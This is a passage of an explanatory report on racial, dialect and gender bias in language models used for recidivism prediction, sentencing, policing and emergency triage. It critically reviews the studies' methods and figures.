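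ProPublica's regression is weaker evidence than it looks because it sorted age into only three bands and had no data on education or employment, which COMPAS takes into account. These limitations could explain some of the 45% difference. But a score that rates Black defendants as higher risk because of their education or employment could still have a disparate impact.

### GPT-3.5 on the same records

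Liu and colleagues, whose income experiment is described earlier, also tested GPT-3.5 on COMPAS records. They gave the model each defendant's sex, race, age band, charge degree, number of prior offences and COMPAS risk category, and asked whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. They grouped race into two categories, African American and everyone else. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a conventional classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

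A model "clears" a defendant when it predicts "Did Not Reoffend", the favourable answer. Both gaps are the figure for African American defendants minus the figure for others, in percentage points, so a negative number means African Americans did worse.

| Method | African Americans cleared | Others cleared | Parity gap | Opportunity gap | Accuracy, African Americans | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
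| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 39.5% | 81.7% | −42.3 | −33.4 | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples | 36.2% | 61.4% | −25.2 | −21.4 | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples with reversed labels | 49.9% | 47.1% | +2.8 | +7.7 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 46.4% | 65.7% | −19.3 | −14.8 | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Random forest | 49.6% | 76.7% | −27.1 | −19.9 | 66.2% | 67.1% |

The zero-shot model was about equally accurate for African American defendants and others, so an audit that compared only accuracy would have missed how its errors differed. Among defendants with no new arrest, it wrongly predicted one for 44% of African Americans and 11% of others. Among those who did have a new arrest, it wrongly predicted none for roughly a quarter of African Americans and 70% of others.

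As on the income task, some parity gap was inevitable because the groups' actual outcomes differed. The published figures imply that about 49% of the African American defendants and 61% of the others had no new arrest, a difference of 12 points.

Adding 50 examples to the prompt shrank both gaps because the model then cleared far fewer defendants who were not African American. It also cleared slightly fewer African American defendants, and among those with no new arrest, the share it cleared fell from 56% to 50%.

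The fine-tuned model had smaller gaps than the forest but was about five percentage points less accurate. It was right for 61.6% of defendants who were not African American, about the same accuracy as predicting that none of them would be arrested again.

### How much of the gap comes from the model

Liu and colleagues attribute much of this gap, like the one on the income task, to a bias inherent in GPT-3.5. Their best evidence is that deleting race from the zero-shot prompt cut the parity gap from 42 points to 24 and the opportunity gap from 33 to 16. The prompt contained no examples, so the model must have learned to associate race with reoffending during training. ProPublica's data and the news coverage of COMPAS were public by then and may have been in the training text.

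The remaining 24 points are much weaker evidence. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports parity gaps of 22 to 26 points between Black and white defendants for four conventional models that received only age, sex, charge degree and criminal history, not race or the COMPAS score. Almost any model that predicts arrests moderately well from these records seems to produce a gap of that size.

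Liu and colleagues' prompt included the COMPAS risk category, which also makes the result harder to interpret. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS rated 41% of Black defendants and 68% of all others low risk. A model that copied the category would have had a parity gap of 26 points without any bias of its own. Leaving that column out would have made the model's own bias easier to isolate.

The comparison with the random forest doesn't consistently support the claim of inherent bias either. Liu and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 with examples had larger disparities on COMPAS than the conventional models. But its parity gap was slightly smaller than the forest's (25 points against 27), and its opportunity gap was only slightly larger (21 against 20). GPT-3.5 was also less accurate.

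They also treat the result with reversed labels as confirmation, since reversing the labels almost closed the gaps. But accuracy fell below that of a coin toss, which would also treat the groups equally. Any classifier that learns from its examples, including a random forest with no prior knowledge of race, will tend to reverse its pattern when the labels are reversed.

Removing the line that stated the defendant's race reduced the parity gap by about 18 points, and the model's inherent bias is a convincing explanation for that part of the gap. This result comes from one model and one prompt wording.

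### Newer models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found even larger gaps in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the COMPAS records and compared its results with the average for four types of conventional model. The gaps in this table are absolute values in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap by race | Opportunity gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | 64.3% | 60.8 | 77.8 |
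| GPT-4o mini, 16 random examples | 63.0% | 39.3 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, 16 examples balanced by race and outcome | 60.8% | 55.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, 16 examples with flipped labels | 43.8% | 23.5 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 67.5% | 43.2 | 61.8 |
| Conventional models, uncorrected | 64.6% | 28.7 | 23.6 |
| Conventional models, with correlation tuning | 64.3% | 8.0 | 5.8 |

The uncorrected conventional models had gaps close to those of Liu and colleagues' random forest, so the larger zero-shot gap probably comes from the language model or the prompt rather than from a difference in the records.

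Two earlier findings did not hold for the COMPAS records. Flipped labels still greatly reduced accuracy, but they left gaps of about 25 points. Fine-tuning made GPT-4o mini more accurate than the uncorrected conventional models but left an opportunity gap of 62 points. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the same records, the opportunity gap was only 12 points. A court that fine-tuned one of these models could not assume that its results would apply to the other.

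The choice of examples also had effects that would be hard to predict. Examples balanced by race and outcome produced larger gaps than random examples. The researchers also used a search algorithm to find examples that gave good accuracy and small gaps. One version used only examples of defendants from the disadvantaged group who had not reoffended, and it cut the opportunity gap to 18.5 points. Its accuracy and recall figures imply that the model predicted no reoffending for the great majority of defendants, whether or not they were later arrested again.

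Correlation tuning worked much better. It adjusts the data before training to weaken the statistical link between race and the outcome. In the conventional models, this cut the parity gap from 29 points to 8 and barely reduced accuracy. It also helped the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, whose gaps fell to 12 and 5 points. However, the method requires labelled records.

Li and colleagues tested more capable models, including GPT-5, only on Census income data. Without examples, GPT-5 classified 83% of people correctly, compared with 77% for GPT-4o mini, but its opportunity gap between women and men was 32 points, compared with 18 for GPT-4o mini. Uncorrected conventional models had 85% accuracy and a gap of 10 points. More capable language models did not have smaller gaps on that task, but this is only weak evidence of how GPT-5 would treat defendants.

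The choice of test set can also make a language model look fairer. Several earlier studies used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from such a set to a random sample of the income data, GPT-4o mini's average parity gap between the sexes rose from 7 points to 16, while the opportunity gap stayed at about 9 points.

### Writing a fairness rule into the prompt

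A simpler approach is to tell the model to be fair. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) discusses earlier attempts that used instructions such as "assign labels equally across groups". It describes the results as promising but inconsistent, partly because answers depend on the exact wording. If the instruction fails, a developer using a commercial model can't see why and has to try another wording.

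A rule about equal rates is also hard for a model to follow when each prompt describes a single defendant. Without a record of its other answers, the model can't check whether it has predicted "won't reoffend" for too few people from one group, so any adjustment in a group's favour would be a guess. The model would also need to use each defendant's race, either given or inferred, and changing an answer on that basis would raise the problem of disparate treatment.

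Xian and colleagues enforce the rule outside the language model instead. They remove race and sex from the record and ask the model for the probability that the person will reoffend and the probability that they belong to each racial group. They then use labelled cases to correct these probabilities and train a small classifier on them, with a limit on how much its results may differ between groups. Across their five datasets, this generally gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than the uncorrected predictions. The method works with commercial models such as GPT-4o as long as their answer probabilities are available.

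On COMPAS, the guesses about race added nothing useful. The model's outputs identified a defendant's race with a balanced accuracy of 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Yet the gaps between groups exceeded 20 points even when the input left out race. Records can produce a large gap between groups while being a poor guide to any one defendant's race, because the groups differ on average in criminal history.

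### Arrests are not crimes

All of these results use a new arrest as the label for reoffending. Northpointe's validation study also counted arrests, but only those that led to a charge and a court filing. An arrest depends on what the defendant did, but also on where police patrol and whom they stop. The label therefore misses people who reoffend without being arrested and wrongly includes people arrested for something they didn't do.

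An outcome audit based on arrest records can't detect a difference between groups in how often reoffending leads to arrest. Suppose 50 out of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest 40 of those 50 in group A but only 30 in group B. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would have no opportunity gap and identical error rates when measured against arrests. But it would flag 80% of the people who reoffended in group A and 60% in group B.

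The same distortion affects criminal history, one of the main inputs to these models. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that racial profiling influences prior arrests. If police watch one group more closely both before and after the prediction, a model that relies on past arrests will look more accurate, because the same policing produced both the record and the label.

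The Broward records also contain ordinary errors. ProPublica linked scores to court files by name and date of birth, and found a mismatch in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Small differences between models on this dataset, such as the two-point gap in parity between GPT-3.5 with examples and the random forest, therefore deserve little weight.

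## Dialect and judgments about defendants

The COMPAS records describe each defendant in a few columns, so an auditor can delete the one for race. A language model can also read a defendant's own words in a police interview, a letter to the judge or a text message, and those words can signal race even if race is not stated in the prompt. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which "She be running" means that she usually runs.

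### The matched-guise experiments

In "AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (*Nature*, August 2024), Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King tested whether language models judge people by their use of African American English. They adapted the matched guise, a method from linguistics described in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024). In the classic version, one bilingual speaker reads the same text aloud in two languages, and listeners describe the speaker. Because the text and the speaker stay the same, any difference in the descriptions comes from the language.

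Hofmann and colleagues used more than 2,000 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in Standard American English. Gupta's *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* quotes one pair, in which the first version begins "Why you trippin I ain't even did nothin" and the second begins "Why are you overreacting? I didn't even do anything". The researchers put each version into a prompt that ended with a phrase such as "He is", then compared how probable different adjectives were as the next word. They tested OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's T5 and Facebook's RoBERTa.

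People had rated the adjectives from −2 (least favourable) to +2 (most favourable). When the prompt stated that a person was Black, GPT-3.5 produced adjectives such as "brilliant" and "ambitious", with an average rating of about 1.3. When the only clue to race was the dialect, the average was about −1.2. In surveys, the adjectives that Americans chose for Black people averaged about −1 in 1933 and slightly above 0 in 2012.

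In the first of two experiments, language models had to convict or acquit someone of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a text in either African American English or Standard American English. The models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of Standard American English 62.1% of the time, according to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. In the second experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose between life in prison and death. They chose death for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the speakers of Standard American English.

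Larger models were less negative when the prompt named race but more negative when it gave only the dialect. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the higher-rated answers. This training raised the average rating from below 0 to above 1 when the prompt named race, but it left the ratings based on dialect almost unchanged. An auditor who only asked one of these models to describe Black people would have concluded that it was free of prejudice.

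### From one sentence to a courtroom

The prompts for the murder cases included a tweet but no facts about the crime, and the models still convicted 62% of the speakers of Standard American English. The rates therefore show which way a model leans when it has to guess, but they are weak evidence of how often it would convict in a real case. The gap in verdicts was also modest by a common measure, the four-fifths rule. The models acquitted 37.9% of the Standard American English speakers and 31.3% of the other group, a ratio of 0.83, which would narrowly pass. A five-point gap in death sentences would still be extremely serious if it appeared in real cases.

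Whether a model judges defendants differently by dialect probably depends on how clearly the rest of the file settles the question. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,800 answers from 11 models that had to prioritise emergency calls. The models treated people differently by religious appearance, gender and race when the seriousness of the incident was ambiguous, but the differences largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear. The study didn't test dialect. If dialect works the same way, the gap would be unusually large when the prompt contains no facts and small when the file contains strong evidence. But judges often make decisions that the file doesn't settle, such as whether to grant bail or where to set a sentence within a legal range.

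Dialect can also lead to harm through transcription errors, which the experiment doesn't cover. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which court transcribers misrecorded testimony in African American English often enough to distort the record. A language model that summarised such a transcript would repeat the errors even if it were not biased against the speaker.

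People show this bias too. King had found that listeners thought a speaker was more likely to be a criminal if the speaker gave an alibi in African American English. A court considering a language model therefore needs to compare it with current staff as well as with a perfectly neutral judge.

### Repetitions on newer models

Dialect still strongly affects some newer models' answers. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on matched texts in the two dialects. The table shows the average difference between dialects in how often the models answered "yes" to a question about the text or its author.

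| Question | African American English minus Standard American English, percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 | 19 of 19 |

The first row is the weakest evidence of prejudice, because a model could be predicting how most employers would react to an informal text. That doesn't explain the judgments about intelligence. The answers about hiring also depended on how the text signalled race, since all 19 models favoured applicants with Black names over applicants with white names. Törnberg used only 15 pairs of personal introductions and 20 pairs of messages, and wrote the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features. Real speech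 may contain fewer of them.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found smaller effects with the tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They measured the gaps with Cohen's d, here the average difference between paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences; 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulateness and below 0.2 for determination.

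The gaps generally grew when the models received both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. This increase matters for any system that ranks people, and a test that submits one text at a time would not detect it.

Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect in the prompt often made the bias worse. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because Hofmann and colleagues named the person's race. A model may have learned to avoid negative statements about Black people but not about a dialect that the prompt calls African American.

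Abdullah and Orji came closest to a null result. They tested ten models with openly available weights on 260 sentences, using adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use to describe someone. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after a sentence in African American English. They then replaced the dialect sentences with trivial statements, such as that a person likes red or blue. These also shifted the probabilities, and the effect of dialect was only modestly larger.

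Part of the effect may come from the text being unfamiliar to the models. Some opposite adjectives, such as "dirty" and "clean", both became more likely after African American English, which a consistent stereotype would not produce. The dialect was also much harder for the models to predict. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a dialect was to predict and how strongly the models associated it with negative adjectives. But that figure can be reproduced from only four points, one for each variety of English in the study, so it is weak evidence. In addition, a language model wrote the sentences for one variety, Nigerian Standard English, which may be why they were so easy for the models to predict.

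The finding about human feedback has held up better. Hofmann and colleagues compared finished models, which can differ in many ways besides their training on feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) instead applied three kinds of feedback training to Llama 3 8B. None of them substantially changed the traits that the model associated with each dialect. Llama 3 linked both very good and very bad traits to African American English, and neutral traits to Standard American English. In the models that Barnhart and colleagues compared, the traits most associated with African Americans were negative on average when the prompt named race, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues had found.

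Together, the four studies make it likely that many current models still respond to dialect, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the question and the model. None repeated the experiments on convictions and death sentences, so those gaps have been shown only in the older models.

### Sentences and appeals from case files

Court judgments allow a more realistic test because they describe the facts of a case and the sentence the judge imposed. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, wealth or household registration, or the judge's age. They then asked 16 language models to work out sentences for the resulting 177,100 versions. They excluded some combinations in which the detail was legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

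Changing a detail altered the answer in roughly 15% to 18% of judgments, even at the setting that makes a model's answers least random. Some of these changes may still be noise, so the researchers ran a regression for each detail to see whether it consistently raised or lowered sentences. Across 96 such comparisons, about five would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models in the main analysis had more significant results than chance would explain.

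Where the defendant's sex or household registration had a significant effect, models generally gave shorter sentences to women and longer ones to people registered in rural areas. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges. The models that predicted real sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased, which suggests that they had learned some of the courts' biases. But sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, also affected some sentences, so the models must have learned some associations elsewhere.

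The number of significant results doesn't show how many months any detail added to a prison sentence. The test for chance also treats the 96 comparisons as independent, although they drew on the same collection of judgments. The effects of some details are poor evidence of unfairness. Court level had one of the most consistent effects, but higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model could reasonably infer that the crime was worse.

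The models' inaccuracy was a bigger problem. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219%. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so many of the models' sentences must have been far too long. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and newer ones may be more accurate. However, release date made no significant difference to bias within this group.

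Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, found no such bias in an experiment with a fuller case file. They gave GPT-4o an appeal against a war crimes conviction, including the agreed facts, both sides' arguments, and summaries of the trial judgment and an earlier case. The defendant was either a remorseful peacemaker or an unrepentant man who had mocked the court, and the earlier case supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. They ran each of the four combinations 25 times and compared GPT-4o's decisions with those of 31 US federal judges who had decided the same appeal.

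GPT-4o followed the earlier case, and the defendant's character did not significantly affect its decisions. When the earlier case supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs with the sympathetic defendant and in 24 of 25 with the other defendant. The judges upheld it about 40% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and every time for the other. The exact percentages are imprecise because only 31 judges were spread over four versions, but sympathy had a statistically significant effect on the judges' decisions.

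This null result provides little information about race or dialect. The sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the other a Serb, so nationality and character changed together and any effects could have cancelled out. GPT-4o also upheld nearly every conviction when the earlier case supported it, so sympathy could hardly have changed the outcome in half of the runs. All 100 runs concerned one case, so they can't show how the model would treat defendants in general. Posner and Saran did get largely similar results from other models.

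More recent models respond to what a defendant says, though inconsistently. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, used GPT-5.4 to write 500 criminal cases in which the right verdict was debatable, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Twenty models then played jurors with different backgrounds and political views, making 432,000 decisions. Adding an emotional statement from the defendant left the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. On average, it made verdicts harsher in 15 of the 20 models and more lenient in the other five. The simulated jurors were also generally harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds differed from their own. But the prompts told the models what kind of person to imitate, so the results don't show how they would treat the same defendants without an assigned role.

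*IBPS* (2025) describes a system that predicts the outcome of a bail application and writes reasons for it. Its developers compiled 150,430 bail judgments from India's High Courts, with details such as age, health and criminal history. More than 75% of India's prisoners are awaiting trial, so faster decisions could help many people. But the system's labels are judges' past decisions, which may reflect bias, as arrest records do.

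### What police and courts use language models for

Police use language models mainly for paperwork. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a system that turns speech-recognition transcripts into draft reports. Officers who used it rated the drafts 4.46 out of 5 on average and said it saved about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual writing time. In a separate double-blind study, experts compared 113 pairs of reports written with and without the system, on criteria including completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

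Those results don't show whether the drafts are equally accurate for everyone. Speech recognition works less well for some dialects. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2017 study that found significantly more errors for speakers of Scottish English. To check whether the drafts are less accurate for some dialects, a police force would need to compare them with the recordings separately for speakers of each dialect.

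Other tools summarise existing files. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) names Microsoft Copilot and Truleo, an American product for police, as deployed examples. It quotes an endorsement of Truleo for producing timelines and summaries from case files and recommending "investigative next steps". It also warns that language models can strengthen the sentiment of the original text, so a slightly hostile description of a suspect could become clearly hostile.

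The evidence on risk assessment is thinner. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that using a language model to fill in an offender's risk assessment could introduce bias, and that an inflated score could contribute to someone's imprisonment. The paper describes a possible harm and doesn't establish that probation services use language models this way.

Posner and Saran say that judges and arbitrators already use general-purpose models, and Wu reports that some lawyers have begun rehearsing trials in front of simulated jurors. Neither claim means that language models are deciding criminal cases.

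The experiments on dialect and sentencing tested general-purpose models with researchers' own prompts. They did not test the fairness of Truleo, of Copilot in police work or of the report-drafting system, whose instructions and source documents could make the results better or worse.

The effect on a defendant also depends on how officials use the output. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on conventional risk scores. In one experiment it covers, judges followed the recommendations of a score called the PSA 70% of the time. Judges with and without the score did not differ significantly in their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending. Overriding a score can also introduce bias. In another study, judges who departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Judges can see a recommendation and reject it, but they would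 have to read the original file to notice an omission or a hostile phrase in a summary, which makes those errors harder to correct.

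## Emergency department triage

A triage nurse in an emergency department has a few minutes to decide which patients can wait, based on their main complaint, vital signs and appearance. Most of this information fits into a few lines of text, so a language model can attempt the same task without labelled examples.

Most US emergency departments use the five-level Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language*. The definitions below come from the prompt that Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave to their models in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. The shares are from the 407,428 visits to a Boston hospital from which Young and Matthews drew the cases for EQUITRIAGE.

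| Level | Patient's condition | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs an immediate life-saving intervention | 5.9% |
| 2 | High risk, altered mental state, or severe pain or distress | 33.5% |
| 3 | Stable, likely to need two or more resources, such as blood tests and a scan | 53.6% |
| 4 | Stable, likely to need one resource | 6.8% |
| 5 | Stable, likely to need none | 0.2% |

Under-triage means giving a patient too low a priority. It harms that patient, whose heart attack, stroke or appendicitis goes untreated for longer, or who gives up and leaves. Over-triage means giving a patient too high a priority. Much of its harm falls on others in the queue, because the patient takes a bed or a doctor that someone sicker needs.

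A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model's errors are over-triage or under-triage. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from MedJev's) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 visits to the same Boston hospital. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o rated 11% of patients more urgent than the nurse had and 32% less urgent. When the researchers added 40 similar past cases to the prompt, it rated 18% more urgent and 14% less urgent. Total errors fell by about a quarter, but under-triage fell by more than half.

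Nurses also make many triage errors. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a study of 74,564 behavioural health visits, found that nurses over-triaged 57.1% of the children and under-triaged 8.5%. Under-triage was somewhat more common when the family preferred Spanish (10.4%) than English (8.3%). *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) used a language model to look for bias in human triage at a Bordeaux hospital. According to Young and Matthews, the same presentation received a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman. A model that agreed perfectly with nurses would therefore reproduce some bias.

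### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports one of the largest audits of this kind. The researchers tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, each written in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social and demographic description. The models gave more than 1.7 million answers about triage priority, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

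Language models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that the models also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients, and often recommended basic tests or none for low-income patients with the same symptoms.

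The researchers decided which differences were unjustified by comparing each model's answers with doctors' answers to the cases and with the model's own answers when the case gave no identity (Healthcare Innovation, *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*, 2025). The differences persisted after correction for multiple tests, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported them.

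The most widely quoted result is that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. This figure compares the models' recommendations with medical need, so it would also be high for a model that refers far too many patients of every kind. It therefore probably overstates the effect of identity alone.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers only compared models' answers with and without a stated patient identity. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 invented clinic cases. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for patients with no stated identity, 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients and 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women. These effects are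 much smaller than sixfold, though the specialty, the models and some of the groups also differed.

The models were more likely to recommend urgent care for Black and unhoused patients, so they did not simply give these patients lower priority. The patients could still be harmed by an unnecessary invasive procedure, or by a doctor who attributes a physical symptom to their mental health.

### The same patient as a woman and as a man

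EQUITRIAGE looked at gender in more detail. One of its cases reads "Keisha, 59-year-old female", with abdominal pain, rapid breathing, a list of vital signs and a pain level of 8. A second version changes only the name and gender, to "DeShawn, 59-year-old male". The clinical details are real, but Young and Matthews invented the first names to match each patient's recorded race.

They built 9,346 such pairs, plus 22 unpaired cases, such as prostate complaints, in which a swap would make no sense. Five models assessed all 18,714 descriptions under four prompts and gave 374,275 usable answers. The table shows the results for the standard prompt. The direction ratio is the number of flips that gave the woman the less urgent level, divided by the number that gave it to the man. The calibration gap is the largest difference between women's and men's hospital admission rates at any level the model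 assigned.

| Model | Flip rate | Direction ratio | Calibration gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 2.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 2.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 2.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman and the man the same triage level in 88% of pairs. The woman got the less urgent level in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in about 3.8%. Among the pairs where its answer changed, the model therefore under-triaged women about 2.15 times as often as men.

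"Under-triage" here also means only that one copy ranked below the other, not that its level was wrong.

Chest pain produced the largest imbalance. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10, and the same ratio for Gemini-3-Flash was 4.83. This is worrying because women with heart attacks already tend to wait longer for evaluation than men. Among people in hospital with heart attacks, women's excess risk of death is greatest under 50, but Gemini-3-Flash's ratio was higher for patients over 65 (2.13) than for those aged 18 to 44 (0.91). An audit that covered only the patients doctors are known to misjudge would therefore have missed most of the problem.

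All five models also rarely assigned patients of either sex to level 1, which is a more basic error than the gender flips and a greater danger to the sickest patients. Nurses had assigned 16.8% of the sampled patients to level 1, but Gemini-3-Flash assigned only 1.6% and moved 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients to level 2. Lee, Shang and colleagues found that GPT-4o also rarely used level 1.

### How a calibrated model can still rank women lower

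DeepSeek-V3.1 had the strongest tilt against women in the swap test, but it also tied with Gemini-3-Flash for the smallest calibration gap. Both results can hold because the swap test measures whether changing a patient's gender changes the assigned triage level, while calibration measures whether a given level means the same thing for women and men.

Suppose a model triages the same 1,000 patients twice, described first as men and then as women, and uses only levels 2 and 3. When they are described as men, it puts 500 at each level. The hospital admits 58% of those at level 2 and 43% of those at level 3, close to the actual rates for DeepSeek-V3.1. When they are described as women, the model moves a net 44 patients from level 2 to level 3, which matches the difference between 8.2% and 3.8%. These patients are borderline, so assume the hospital admits half of them.

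| | Described as men | Described as women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at level 2 | 500 | 456 |
| Admitted from level 2 | 290 (58.0%) | 268 (58.8%) |
| Patients at level 3 | 500 | 544 |
| Admitted from level 3 | 215 (43.0%) | 237 (43.6%) |

The admission rates for women and men differ by less than one percentage point at both levels, so the model easily passes the calibration test. Yet 44 in every 1,000 women wait longer than they would have as men. The women moved from level 2 to level 3 were less ill than most level 2 patients and more ill than most level 3 patients, so moving them barely changed the admission rate at either level.

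The calibration result is less reassuring for two other reasons. If doctors also underestimate women's illnesses when they decide whom to admit, comparing the model's predictions with those decisions will not reveal the model's error. The paper also does not make clear whether the calibration test included the swapped copies. If it did, each patient appeared once as a woman and once as a man, and the test gives little evidence of how well calibrated the model is for real women and men.

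### Hiding the patient's name, age and gender

Young and Matthews tried removing the details that cause the problem by deleting the line with the patient's name, age and gender and replacing "he" and "she" with "they". In a separate test, they asked the models to reason step by step. Agreement in the table is weighted kappa, which measures how well the model's triage levels match the nurses'. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

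| Model | Flip rate, standard | Flip rate, details hidden | Flip rate, step by step | Agreement, standard | Agreement, details hidden | Agreement, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 46.9% | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.6% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 57.5% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 46.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
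| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 0.44 | 0.21 | −0.02 |

Hiding the details nearly eliminated Gemini-3-Flash's flips and reduced agreement only slightly. Young and Matthews conclude that this works for only some models.

For the models whose flips continued, a simpler explanation is that they give different answers to identical prompts. Once the software has removed the name, age and gender, the two copies of a case should be the same text, so any remaining flips can't be a reaction to gender. Young and Matthews measured the noise floor directly only for Gemini-3-Flash. If the other models are as unstable as these figures imply, most or all of the flips by Mistral-Small-3.2 and Nemotron-3-Super under the standard prompt could be noise. This comparison is rough because missing ages may have made the answers somewhat less stable.

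The evidence of bias in DeepSeek-V3.1 holds despite this objection because it depends on the direction of the flips, and random flips should favour women and men equally often. DeepSeek-V3.1's ratio was 2.15 with the details visible, compared with exactly 1.00 with them hidden. There is much weaker support for the claim that all five models react to gender more than chance would explain. The results support it clearly for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, and probably for GPT-4.1-Nano.

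A nurse needs to know a patient's age, since chest pain means something different at 25 than at 75. Young and Matthews therefore ran an age-preserving test that removed the name and gender but kept the age. DeepSeek-V3.1's direction ratio was 1.25 in this test, compared with 1.00 when age was also hidden. Young and Matthews infer that age, alone or together with the symptoms, accounts for the remaining bias.

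That inference doesn't follow, because a woman and her male twin have the same age, so age alone can't distinguish them once name and gender are removed. The full test also compared the model's answers to two stripped copies with each other, while the age-preserving test compared its answer to each stripped copy with its answer to the original text, which still included the name and gender. The ratio of 1.25 may just reflect the gender in the original.

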